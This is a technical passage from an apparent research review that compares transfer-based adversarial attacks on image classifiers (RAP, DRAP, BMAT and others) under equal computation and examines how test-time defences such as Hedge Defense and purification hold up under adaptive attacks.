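In the main comparison, DRAP uses its 200 surrogates, while the other attacks use only the five pretrained networks. The table shows these untargeted results alongside tests in which versions of RAP and CWA also use the 200 models. The 31 targets include normally and adversarially trained networks, some convolutional and some transformer-style.

| Attack | Surrogates | Convolutional, normal | Transformer-style, normal | Convolutional, adversarially trained | Transformer-style, adversarially trained | All targets |
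|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 5 | 45.2% | 19.5% | 15.2% | 12.0% | 25.4% |
| CWA | 5 | 59.6% | 25.3% | 21.8% | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| RAP, adapted | 200 | 77.4% | 47.0% | 19.9% | 14.3% | 43.9% |
| CWA, adapted | 200 | 80.2% | 39.0% | 23.9% | 19.8% | 44.9% |
| DRAP without n_k | 200 | 77.7% | 36.3% | 24.1% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| DRAP | 200 | 80.3% | 42.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% | 46.2% |

DRAP leads RAP by 20.8 points in the main comparison and by 2.3 points when both use the same models. Its lead over CWA shrinks from 11.7 points to 1.3. Even with five surrogates, SIA, an attack that transforms different regions of the image at random, averages 45.1% and beats DRAP on both groups of normally trained targets.

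DRAP also scores higher overall in the targeted tests, which use a budget of 16/255, at 43.5% against 19.5% for CWA and 5.4% for RAP. On adversarially trained targets, however, it is almost matched by AdaEA, an ensemble attack that reweights its surrogates as it runs. AdaEA reaches 13.3% on the convolutional networks and 11.4% on the transformer-style ones, against 13.4% and 11.4% for DRAP, although AdaEA uses only the five pretrained models.

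Inner perturbations and ensembles complement each other in these tests, but they don't contribute equally. With the 200 surrogates fixed, adding n_k raised average success by 1.1 to 2.5 points, depending on the base attack. The 2.5-point gain came mainly from normally trained transformer-style targets. RAP's shared perturbation did even better on those targets, but did worse than no inner perturbation on adversarially trained ones. CWA's sharpness-aware step had a similarly mixed effect, so adding flatness to an ensemble may not help against every target.

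Searching for flat regions also can't make up for a missing kind of surrogate model. In the DRAP experiments, leaving out every normally trained convolutional surrogate cut success against targets of that kind from 80.3% to 47.8%, even though the attack still searched for flat regions on all the remaining models. Leaving out only half of those surrogates made little difference.

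## Do these attacks transfer better when computation is held equal?

Most papers compare attacks after the same number of updates to δ. With its usual settings, RAP computes nine gradients per update and I-FGSM computes one, so an attacker with limited computing time can't use such a comparison to choose between them. Fixing the total number of gradients is fairer, although two attacks with equal totals may still differ in running time, memory and the number of surrogate models they need.

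### RAP at equal numbers of updates

Qin and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran every attack for 400 updates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding RAP to I-FGSM raised untargeted success from 34.6% to 57.0% on Inception v3 and from 79.2% to 91.5% on DenseNet-121. The gain depended heavily on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, adding RAP left success on ResNet-50 almost unchanged (53.7% without RAP and 53.0% with it) and raised success on Inception v3 only from 22.0% to 24.7%.

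They also added RAP to a stronger base attack that combines momentum, small translations and random resizing. The table gives this base attack's success rates with and without the late-start version of RAP, using ResNet-50 as the source model.

| Target | Untargeted | Untargeted with RAP | Targeted | Targeted with RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 99.8% | 100% | 74.9% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 62.8% | 81.5% |
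| NASNet-Large | 89.0% | 97.5% | 32.1% | 62.5% |
| Inception v3 | 85.7% | 96.9% | 10.9% | 33.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 42.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Untargeted attacks on the convolutional networks had little room to improve, so the targeted results are more informative. RAP nearly doubled targeted success on NASNet-Large and tripled it on Inception v3. Against ViT-B/16, a transformer, it raised untargeted success by 15 percentage points, but the targeted attack still failed on more than 98% of the images.

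Qin and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose model they couldn't inspect. They used ResNet-50 to make targeted examples from 500 photographs, with the combined attack plus Admix, which mixes a little of another photograph into the image before computing each gradient. The attack succeeded on 232 images (46.4%) without RAP and 342 (68.4%) with it. They counted a success if the target label, or one they judged close in meaning, appeared anywhere among the ten labels the service returned. Both rates would probably be lower if the target had to come first.

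In all these comparisons, RAP used about seven times as many gradients as the base attack alone. Running the base attack for longer probably wouldn't have made it transfer as well as RAP, since PGD transferred hardly any better after 40 steps than after ten in Liu and colleagues' BMAT tests. But an attacker can use extra gradients for something other than more steps.

### Other ways to spend the gradients

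In untargeted tests by Qin and colleagues, random resizing and padding needed much less computation than RAP, with only one gradient per update. It raised the success of I-FGSM attacks crafted on ResNet-50 to 57.7% on Inception v3, slightly more than RAP did. On DenseNet-121 it reached 99.0%, compared with 91.5% for RAP. Resizing is therefore the better first choice when computation is limited. Combining the two raised success on Inception v3 to 82.9%, so RAP contributes something that resizing doesn't.

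Their appendix compares attacks that use similar amounts of computation. They extended the combined attack with EOT by averaging the gradients of ten random resizings at each update instead of one. They also tried ghost networks, which randomly rescale some of the surrogate's internal connections so the model differs slightly each time. The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The gradient counts follow from the settings, assuming that the attacker draws one ghost network per update and that RAP's inner loop doesn't resize the image, as in its main experiments.

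| Attack | Gradients | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack | 400 | 74.9% | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| With EOT | 4,000 | 76.9% | 66.9% | 11.2% |
| With RAP | 3,600 | 78.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% |
| With late-start RAP | 2,800 | 88.5% | 81.5% | 33.2% |
| With RAP and EOT | 7,200 | 86.1% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| With ghost networks | 400 | 85.9% | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| With ghost networks and late-start RAP | 2,800 | 89.6% | 87.7% | 49.7% |

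RAP did better than EOT on all three targets with slightly fewer gradients, and by 17 points on Inception v3. This is good evidence that RAP's advantage doesn't come only from computing more gradients. Averaging over more resizings was evidently a poor use of the extra gradients, perhaps because the combined attack already draws a new resizing at every update and its momentum averages over those draws.

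Ghost networks came within three percentage points of late-start RAP's success rate on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 with a seventh of the gradient computations, and they beat RAP without the late start on both. RAP was clearly better only on Inception v3. Combining the two methods raised success on that network to 49.7%, far above either alone, so varying the surrogate and perturbing the input seem to correct different weaknesses.

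Variance tuning, which steadies each update using gradients from random points nearby, also achieves much of RAP's gain. Averaged over 12 pairs of surrogate and target models, the combined attack succeeded on 88.5% of untargeted attempts alone, 93.3% with variance tuning and 95.4% with late-start RAP. The gap between variance tuning and RAP was wider for targeted attacks, where the combined attack succeeded on 22.9% of attempts alone, 31.4% with variance tuning and 37.9% with RAP.

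Unequal computation may also explain part of the earlier finding that success generally rose with RAP's inner radius. Qin and colleagues kept the inner step size at 2/255 in those tests, so each update used two gradients in the smallest neighbourhood and 11 in the largest. Extra inner steps also improved success when the radius was fixed.

### A fixed number of backward passes

Liu and colleagues compared PGD, RAP, BETAK and BMAT at fixed numbers of backward passes, which compute the gradients. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged the results over four ordinary convolutional networks, three transformers and three adversarially trained networks.

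| Attack | Backward passes | Convolutional targets | Transformers | All ten targets | Runtime | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 10.93% | 7.16% | 8.24% | 2.68 s | 3.21 GB |
| PGD | 40 | 11.05% | 6.70% | 8.00% | 3.15 s | 3.22 GB |
| RAP | 40 | 7.31% | 3.71% | 5.44% | 3.07 s | 3.75 GB |
| RAP | 400 | 13.74% | 7.47% | 9.68% | 6.91 s | 5.46 GB |
| BETAK | 40 | 17.16% | 9.25% | 12.06% | 6.37 s | 22.69 GB |
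| BMAT | 40 | 22.52% | 11.34% | 15.03% | 4.64 s | 7.89 GB |

At 40 passes, RAP transferred worse than PGD. With eight inner steps, 40 passes allow only four complete updates of δ, and at the original step size of 2/255 those four updates can move a pixel by at most 8/255. The late-start version wouldn't have begun its inner search, since it waits for 100 updates. Qin and colleagues also found that RAP falls behind its base attack early on. The result is useful to someone who can compute only 40 gradients, but it's a poor test of RAP as its inventors meant it to run.

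With 400 passes, RAP overtook PGD, beating PGD's 40-pass result by 1.7 points, a small gain for ten times the computation. The original experiments used far more computation still, at 2,800 or 3,600 gradients. BMAT did better than RAP with a tenth of the passes and in less time.

BMAT probably did more computation than its 40 passes suggest. In a related test, Liu and colleagues used three rounds of ten inner steps and a final attack of ten steps, which makes 40. If they used the same settings here, that count leaves out the stand-in's gradients and the linear systems. The runtimes give a rough estimate of this extra work. Each additional pass took PGD about 0.016 seconds and RAP about 0.011 seconds. BMAT took 1.49 seconds longer than PGD with 40 passes, enough time for PGD or RAP to compute roughly 95 to 140 more gradients. BMAT would then have used the equivalent of 135 to 180 passes, still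 well below the 400 that RAP had when it performed worse.

Counting gradients also doesn't account for what the attacker knows. If BMAT used Inception v3 as its stand-in here, as in the main experiments, it had access to two networks, while PGD and RAP had access to only one. Liu and colleagues did not report results for the single-surrogate version of BMAT in this comparison.

The PGD figures also don't match those elsewhere in the same paper. PGD with ten steps averages 13.4% in the main results, on the same ten targets, but 8.24% here. With 40 steps it averages 13.7% in the test of attack length and 8.00% here, while BMAT falls from 18.6% to 15.03%. Liu and colleagues give no reason. They may have used different images, or counted only those the target had classified correctly before the attack. The counting rule can't explain the whole difference, because it would have lowered both averages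 by similar amounts, and PGD's fell by 5.7 points compared with 3.6 for BMAT.

The mismatch changes the size of BMAT's lead over PGD (7.0 points in the equal-budget comparison, 4.9 in the other) but not the order of the attacks. That order should still count for less than one from a neutral party, because BMAT's inventors chose the budget and the settings for every rival. They also left out the strongest low-compute competitors, such as MEF.

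### Does flatness cause transfer?

If flatness explains why these attacks transfer, an attacker should look for the way to obtain it with the least computation. Most of the evidence for that explanation is correlational. Flatness-seeking attacks produce examples around which the surrogate's loss changes less, and those examples also fool more targets. But these attacks also differ from plain ones in other ways, such as how many gradients they compute and where they compute them, so flatness might not be what causes the transfer. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their support for the link is experimental, without a theoretical analysis. Qiu and colleagues say much the same in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024).

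The theorem in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* amounts to an upper bound on an attack's failure rate, so it can't establish that flatness improves transfer. Suppose the bound is 30% of targets for a flat example and 60% for a sharp one. The true failure rates could still be 25% for the flat example and 10% for the sharp one. The bound is a reason to try flatter examples, but experiments are needed to show that they transfer better.

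The most direct experiments deliberately change flatness and measure the effect on transfer. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) did this by changing how the surrogate was trained. It changed flatness in weight space, whereas RAP looks for flatness in image space. Flat weights don't guarantee that every adversarial example is flat in image space, so the two kinds of flatness need separate evidence.

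Surrogates are known to make more transferable examples if their training stops well before their own accuracy peaks. A common explanation was that networks learn robust features first and brittle ones later. Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates on versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mostly robust or mostly brittle features. Early stopping helped equally in both cases, which doesn't follow from that explanation.

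Transfer instead followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. On CIFAR-10, transfer peaked just after the learning rate dropped, when the loss also became flatter around the weights. When Gubri and colleagues moved the drop to a different epoch, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although changing the learning rate affects more than flatness.

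They then trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimisation, widening its neighbourhood from the usual radius of 0.05 to 0.3. With a budget of 4/255 and ten ImageNet targets, average success rose from 17.8% with a standard ResNet-50 surrogate to 48.8%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 56.1% to 85.5%. Better accuracy on clean images doesn't explain the improvement, because a smaller ImageNet surrogate trained with the wider neighbourhood was correct on 67.9% of them, compared with 69.8% for the standard version. Regularisation in general doesn't explain it either, because strengthening weight decay, another common form of regularisation, made transfer worse.

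Gubri and colleagues also combined both surrogates with nine existing attack techniques, including RAP. The table gives average success at a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained for flat weights |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| With RAP | 26.2% | 56.2% |
| With momentum | 26.8% | 59.6% |
| With random resizing | 47.0% | 72.5% |

This is the more neutral test of RAP, because Gubri and colleagues were proposing a way to train surrogates, not a rival attack. RAP improved on I-FGSM with both surrogates, but ranked seventh of the nine techniques with the standard surrogate. Momentum did slightly better with one gradient per update, and random resizing did much better. The perturbation budget was a quarter of the 16/255 that Qin and colleagues used, and RAP might compare more favourably at that larger budget or on top of a stronger base attack.

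Gubri and colleagues conclude that RAP and flat weights complement each other, because RAP adds seven to eight points on either surrogate. But momentum adds more on both, without searching for flat regions. The experiment does establish that a better surrogate helps every technique it tested, and plain I-FGSM on the better surrogate scored well above RAP on the standard one.

Sharpness-aware training doubles the number of gradient computations in training, but the attacker trains the network only once. For an attacker who would otherwise download a standard network, the added computation is the whole training run, about 230 million gradients for 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Late-start RAP adds 2,400 gradients for every image it attacks, so it would reach the same total after about 96,000 images. An attacker who starts with a downloaded model and attacks a few hundred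 images would therefore need far less computation with RAP.

It is still uncertain why a surrogate with flat weights helps. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit predictive features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one set of weights. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same features but have different blind spots, so bugs shouldn't transfer.

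An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared ordinary targeted PGD examples with examples designed not to fool identically trained copies of the model. After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that the model had seen in training, the ordinary examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. The non-transferable ones kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

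Examples that fail to transfer are thus also fragile when the image changes. Flatness and transfer would then be correlated even if flatness had no effect of its own, because both would depend on whether an example uses shared features. Crawford and colleagues also report that sharpness-aware training protects a model specifically against bugs. If so, an attack on such a surrogate can rely less on bugs and must rely more on features that other models share, which would explain the results of Gubri and colleagues.

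On this view, an inner perturbation is one of several ways to help an attack avoid blind spots, and random resizing or a better surrogate may do the same with less computation. But the evidence comes only from small images and copies of a single network design, so it may not apply to an attack from a convolutional network to a transformer.

### Restyling the image

Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *STAR*, apply RAP to a different kind of attack, one that redraws a photograph in the style of an artwork. They optimise the whole image to fool the surrogate while penalising four visual faults: lost content, a poor match to the artwork's style, blurred edges and noise. RAP supplies the adversarial part, with 40 inner steps for each update. (The printed equations lower the loss on the correct label, which would help the model, so the signs in the code must differ.)

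With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, STAR fooled five other ImageNet networks 94% of the time on average, compared with 66% for AdvST, the style-transfer attack on which it builds. On Inception v3, STAR reached 84% and RAP 57.0%, but these two rates aren't directly comparable because only RAP is norm-bounded. Norm-bounded attacks with the same budget all choose from the same set of images, so a higher success rate means a better choice within that set. An unrestricted attack such as STAR can also use images outside it. For instance, darkening a patch of sky from a brightness of 200 to 120 changes its pixels by 80, five times a budget of 16. A model may misclassify a heavily restyled photograph simply because it is unlike any image the model was trained on, and a person may also be unsure of the label.

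It isn't clear whether STAR limits the total perturbation. Luo and colleagues call the attack unrestricted, but their settings limit the perturbation to 16/255. Their description also centres the permitted box on the current adversarial image. If the code does this, the box moves with the image and doesn't limit the total perturbation.

Luo and colleagues argue that their ablation confirms that flat regions matter, citing a 28-point drop in transfer without RAP. But the test removed the entire adversarial loss, not just RAP's inner search, so it can't separate RAP's effect from that of an ordinary attack on the surrogate. The drop is measured from 99%, which matches STAR's success on the surrogate itself, whereas its stated success on other models is 95%. The result without the adversarial loss is 71% in the text but 85% in the table. On either figure, restyling alone fooled the model most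 of the time. To measure what RAP adds, Luo and colleagues would have to keep the adversarial loss, remove only the inner search, and give both versions the same number of gradient computations.

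## What happens when the defender perturbs or cleans the attacked input?

In the transfer experiments so far, the target model classified each image as submitted. A defender can first alter the image, either by adding a counter-perturbation or by purification, which usually means running the image through a generative model to remove adversarial changes. If the defender's correction is c, the attacker has to maximise J(x + δ + c(x + δ), y). An attacker who ignores c maximises J(x + δ, y) instead. The resulting δ is within the budget but may work poorly after the correction, so testing a defence with such examples can greatly overstate its robust accuracy.

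Suppose an image has one pixel with a clean value of 0. The model gives the wrong output for any value above 5, and the defender subtracts 2 from every input. An attack that stops at 6, just after it fools the undefended model, fails because the model receives 4. An attacker who knows about the subtraction and has a budget of 8 can submit 8, so the model receives 6 and gives the wrong output. The defence works against a budget of 6, since the model can then receive nothing above 4. An attack that ignores the subtraction and stops at 6 fails under both budgets, so a test has to take the subtraction into account to show that the defence works against only the smaller one.

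### Hedge Defense

Many attacks stop just after the model errs. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) added random noise to finished adversarial examples made against adversarially trained models. On one CIFAR-10 model, the noise raised robust accuracy from 53.56% to 69.33% against FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Against RayS, which queries the model and stops soon after a success, accuracy rose from 59.69% to 71.29%. Against PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the model errs, it rose only from 55.83% to 56.03%.

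Hedge Defense replaces the random noise with an optimised correction. The defender doesn't know which label is right, so they raise the loss on every label at once. With x′ for the image received and J for ordinary cross-entropy, they solve

maximise over ‖c‖∞ ≤ ε_d the sum over all labels k of J(x′ + c, k)

In the main experiments, ε_d is 8/255, the same as the attacker's budget, and the defender takes 20 PGD steps from a random start. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the loss flatter for the correct label than for the others, so attacking all the labels equally should raise the loss more for the wrong labels.

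This explanation doesn't work for two labels, because raising the summed loss then means moving the predicted probabilities away from an even split. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6, the sum is 1.43. It falls to 1.39 at 0.5 and rises to 1.56 at 0.7, so small gradient steps make the model more confident in its mistake. The defence can correct the mistake only if the random start or a large step carries the image across the decision boundary. Wu and colleagues give a two-label linear example in which the correction moves the input towards the correct label, but the defender in that example lowers the sum of the raw scores instead of raising the sum of the cross-entropies. With more labels, the direction depends on how all the scores respond to each pixel, and the correction can repair an error.

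On the strongest CIFAR-10 model tested, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.10% to 90.62%. When an image counted as lost if any of nine attacks succeeded, the gain was only about 2.5 points, from 66.15% to 68.61%. On ImageNet, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 rose from 33.18% to 38.54%. For a network without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD stayed at zero even with the defence.

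All these attacks targeted the undefended model. Wu and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that a defence shouldn't interfere while the attacker is creating an example, and that running Hedge Defense during the attack can make the attack much weaker. But an attacker who knows about the defence can choose how to account for it, and better methods may work even if a naive one fails. Wu and colleagues also report that Hedge Defense withstood several attacks designed with knowledge of it.

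### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries*, choose a correction that makes the model more confident in whatever label it already predicts. If ŷ is the predicted label for the received image, the defender solves

minimise over c the value of J(x′ + c, ŷ)

where J is again cross-entropy. The layer takes two signed gradient steps, usually of size 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Two such steps can change a pixel by 0.3, more than nine times an attacker's budget of 8/255.

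Hedge Defense treats all labels alike and may change the model's prediction, whereas the anti-adversary layer is designed to preserve it. The layer therefore leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any perturbation that fools the original classifier should fool the defended one too. They present the original model's robustness as a lower bound on the layer's worst-case robustness, but it is also an upper bound, since an attacker can reuse every example that fools the original model.

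The layer does make adversarial examples harder to find. It pushes images into regions where the model is very confident, which makes the model's gradients and scores less useful to an attacker. After 10,000 queries by NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 4.8% accuracy without the layer and 72.7% with it. On an adversarially trained model, the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21%.

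Alfarra and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, one query-based attack needs more queries against the layer, or never succeeds if the layer's step is at least as large as the attack's. The proof covers only that attack's search method, so another method might still find adversarial examples. They argue that resistance to black-box attacks matters more in practice because commercial services rarely reveal their models. That is a fair reason to value a defence that slows the search, but an attacker can still transfer examples from a surrogate model or use an attack that needs only the predicted label.

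### Getting a gradient through the defence

A white-box attacker can include the correction when computing gradients. Write g for the gradient of J at the corrected image and D for the matrix of derivatives of c with respect to the received image. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker needs is

(I + D)ᵀg

If the defence consists of differentiable steps, the attacker can backpropagate through them, as BETAK does through the steps of its inner attack. The attacker then has the same problems with memory use and with vanishing or exploding gradients. Some defences also include operations, such as rounding, that have no useful derivative.

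Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) avoids these problems by running the real defence in the forward pass and replacing it with a simpler function in the backward pass. The usual replacement is the identity function, which sets D to zero. The attacker computes g at the corrected image and applies it directly to the submitted one, just as RAP holds its inner perturbation fixed when updating δ. This works well if the correction changes little when the submitted image changes slightly. But if raising a pixel by 1 makes the defender lower it by 2, the corrected pixel falls by 1, and the identity gives the attacker a gradient with the wrong sign.

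A defence with many iterations can differ greatly from the identity even if each step changes the image only a little. The attacker can then train a differentiable network to imitate the defence, use gradients from the defence's intermediate images, or attack a shorter version of it. If the defence is random, the attacker uses EOT to average gradients over several runs.

### Nine defences, tested again

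Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, used these methods on nine defences that optimise or iterate while classifying an image. Some alter the input and others the network's internal activity. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the budget is 2/255. The last column gives the time needed to classify an image, relative to the undefended model.

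| Defence | Originally reported | Re-evaluation | Same model, undefended | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| One-step learned purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
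| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Self-supervised purification adjusts an image until the model gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. It takes five PGD steps for each of 11 correction sizes and keeps the result for which the two outputs differ least. The original accuracy of 51.02% was measured on FGSM examples made on the undefended model. FGSM often beat PGD in the original tests, a common sign that an evaluation is missing stronger attacks. Croce and colleagues used AutoPGD, a variant of PGD, and averaged the gradients at the intermediate images to push every stage of purification towards an error. Accuracy was 3.7% after 1,000 iterations.

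Score-based purification adds noise to the image, removes it with a learned model, and averages the predictions over ten runs. The original evaluation attacked it by treating purification as the identity function when computing gradients, although every step was differentiable. When Croce and colleagues used the real gradients, averaged over 200 random draws, accuracy fell from 69.71% to 33.7%. The defence still substantially helped a network with no robustness of its own, but several adversarially trained models in the table did better without any correction.

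Closed-loop control adds offsets to the network's hidden layers to bring their activity closer to a simpler reconstruction of it. Croce and colleagues couldn't get the trained model, and their own version had 34.5% accuracy under the original kind of attack instead of the reported 50%. When the backward pass treated the offsets as fixed, PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5% and AutoPGD reduced it to 5.6%. Attacking one-step learned purification required no approximation, and AutoPGD reduced its accuracy to 12.6%.

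Transferring AutoAttack examples to a defended model can overstate its robustness. This happened with the stable neural ODE, a defence that passes a network's features through a layer designed to settle at stable values. By default, AutoAttack returns the clean image when it finds no successful perturbation, so most of the transferred images contained no attack. Accuracy on the transferred set was 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead kept the perturbations that most raised the loss, whether or not they had fooled the original model, accuracy fell to 52.2%. An image that the original model only narrowly classifies correctly may be misclassified once the defence changes it.

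The same problem affected contrastive purification, which adjusts an image to suit a network trained to match altered copies of the same picture. It scored 67.0% on examples transferred from AutoAttack, 63.9% on those from AutoPGD, and 58.4% when Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence. Their batches were smaller than in the original work, which may have weakened the defence. AID-purifier, which moves an image towards what a second network recognises as clean, lost more than five points compared with its undefended model. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but Croce and colleagues could get above 40% with ordinary adversarial training.

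The tests of Hedge Defense used two sets of adversarial examples and counted the worse result for each image. One set was made against a five-step version of the defense, averaged over its random starts, and tested on the full 20-step version. The other was transferred from the undefended model. Hedge Defense lowered one model's accuracy from 63.0% to 61.0%, left another's at 59.2%, and raised the third's from 45.0% to 45.2%. The tests used 1,000 images, so a two-point difference is 20 images. The results are stronger evidence against a large benefit than for harm.

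A defender's correction can harm a robust model because the attacker partly controls the correction. With Hedge Defense, the attacker and the defender can each change the image by up to 8/255, so the final image can lie 16/255 from the clean one. Adversarial training typically prepares a CIFAR-10 model for changes of only up to 8/255. An attacker who steers the correction towards an error can use part of the defender's 8/255 as well as their own.

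The anti-adversary layer made no difference against RayS, which uses only predicted labels and so isn't affected by high confidence. Accuracy was 66.6% with and without the layer. This figure overestimates robustness, since examples transferred from the undefended model reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases. Alfarra and colleagues measured 60.53% with AutoAttack on the undefended model, and that figure should also apply with the layer, apart from rare cases where numerical error changes a prediction.

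### Regions that contain only adversarial images

The attacker can also prepare for a correction without knowing what it will be. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, build a whole region of images and prove that the model misclassifies every one. Their method, PARADE, works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary attack many times and fit a box around the adversarial examples it finds.
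2. Use a verifier to compute a linear function that is never higher than the wrong label's lead over any other label, anywhere in the box.
3. If this function is never negative in the box, return the box as certified.
4. Otherwise, shrink the box to remove places where the function is too low, and return to step 2.

Suppose two pixels u and v can each range from 0 to 2, and the verifier's lower bound on the wrong label's lead is u + 2v − 1. The bound is −1 at the corner where both pixels are 0. Trimming every side of the box by 1/3 would raise it to zero but shrink the box to 4/3 by 4/3. Raising only the lower limit of v to 0.5 also brings the bound to zero and leaves a larger box, 2 by 1.5. PARADE uses linear programming to find the uneven cut that keeps the sum of the box's widths as large as possible. In the early rounds, it allows the bound to stay slightly negative, because the verifier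 becomes more precise as the box shrinks and may certify the region later.

If the submitted image and the corrected image both lie in the certified region, the model is wrong however the defender chose the correction, even if the defender knew the right label. The guarantee doesn't cover a correction that takes the image outside the region, where the model may be right or wrong.

The certified regions contain many images but allow little change to each pixel value. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the median box contained about 10⁵⁷³ images, and PARADE took about two minutes to find it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this is an average of only about 1.5 possibilities per value. The initial attacks on this network changed each value by at most 0.008, so no side of a certified box can be longer than 0.016, or about 4/255. Hedge Defense can change a pixel value by 8/255, which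 is enough to leave the box from any point inside it.

Dimitrov and colleagues also tested the centres of their regions against randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They measured an example's strength by the distance around it over which the smoothed model provably kept the wrong label. The centres were about two to six times as strong as the average individual example from the attacks used to build the regions. This result is empirical, because the regions' certificates apply to the original network and the added noise can move an image outside its region. They made both kinds of example on the original network, so the test doesn't show how PARADE would compare with an attack aimed at the smoothed model.

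Certification finds weaknesses that an average success rate can hide. Using EOT, Dimitrov and colleagues built 24 regions for handwritten digits under rotation, scaling and shearing, and random samples from these regions fooled the model 95.5% of the time on average. They then sampled a small part of each region, at the corner nearest the clean image. In 14 of the 24 corners, the success rate was below 50%, and in nine of those it was zero. A defender who moves an image towards the clean original would move it towards these corners. PARADE rules out such gaps, but its verifiers don't yet scale to ImageNet networks.

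### Purification with compression

Lossy compression may remove an adversarial perturbation along with other fine detail. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (August 2025) tested this idea on ImageNet in *Keep It Real*. They compared compressors built only to reproduce the original pixels with others that also fill in plausible detail, a property they call realism. They attacked the compressors with real gradients, an identity backward pass and a network trained to imitate the compressor. They also tried two other attacks. One aimed to maximise the compression error, and the other took gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting.

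The table shows a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy after ten attack steps at 4/255. Hyperprior and CRDR are learned compressors, and CRDR has an adjustable level of realism.

| Compressor | No attack | Real gradients | Identity | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

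No single backward pass is reliable for all three defences. Hyperprior masks its gradients, so attacks using its real gradients almost always fail, and replacing those gradients with random numbers gave much the same accuracy. Using the identity as the backward pass exposes most of Hyperprior's weakness. For CRDR, however, the identity is the worst of the three choices and overstates accuracy by more than 20 points.

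Ten steps were also too few to measure robustness. When Räber and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 400 in a test on 5,000 images, accuracy with high-realism CRDR fell from 36.10% to 19.22% at 4/255, and from 24.36% to 6.46% at 8/255. Realism still helped, since accuracy with the low-realism version fell to 7.68% at 4/255. But the comparisons in which CRDR comes close to purifiers based on diffusion models used ten steps, so we can't tell from them how robust either kind of purifier is.

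Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking doesn't explain the benefit of realism, because the loss around attacked images is no more irregular with high realism than with low. But the loss is about six times as variable with either setting as it is for the classifier alone, so some masking probably remains in both. They also placed CRDR in front of 11 already robust classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one, much as Croce and colleagues found with several earlier defences.

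### Sharpness-aware purification

In February 2026, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, gave the defender an inner perturbation of their own. Their purifier searches near the received image x′ for a corrected image z:

minimise over ‖z − x′‖₂ ≤ ρ the maximum over ‖e‖₂ ≤ r of R(z + e)

R measures how typical an image is, and it tends to be low for images that resemble the training data. To compute it, the defender adds noise to the image, uses a learned model to estimate the image without that noise, and averages the squared error. Errors in the learned model can create narrow false minima in R, so the defender looks for an image whose whole neighbourhood has a low R. The search takes 232 steps of sharpness-aware minimisation, applied to the image z instead of a network's weights.

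In the experiments, attacks were weaker when they ignored the purifier. With ρ = 2 and a budget of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.88% against 20 PGD steps on the classifier alone and 48.17% against 20 steps that took the purifier into account. With ρ = 3, the two figures were 84.17% and 69.08%. The larger radius also lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 85.68%.

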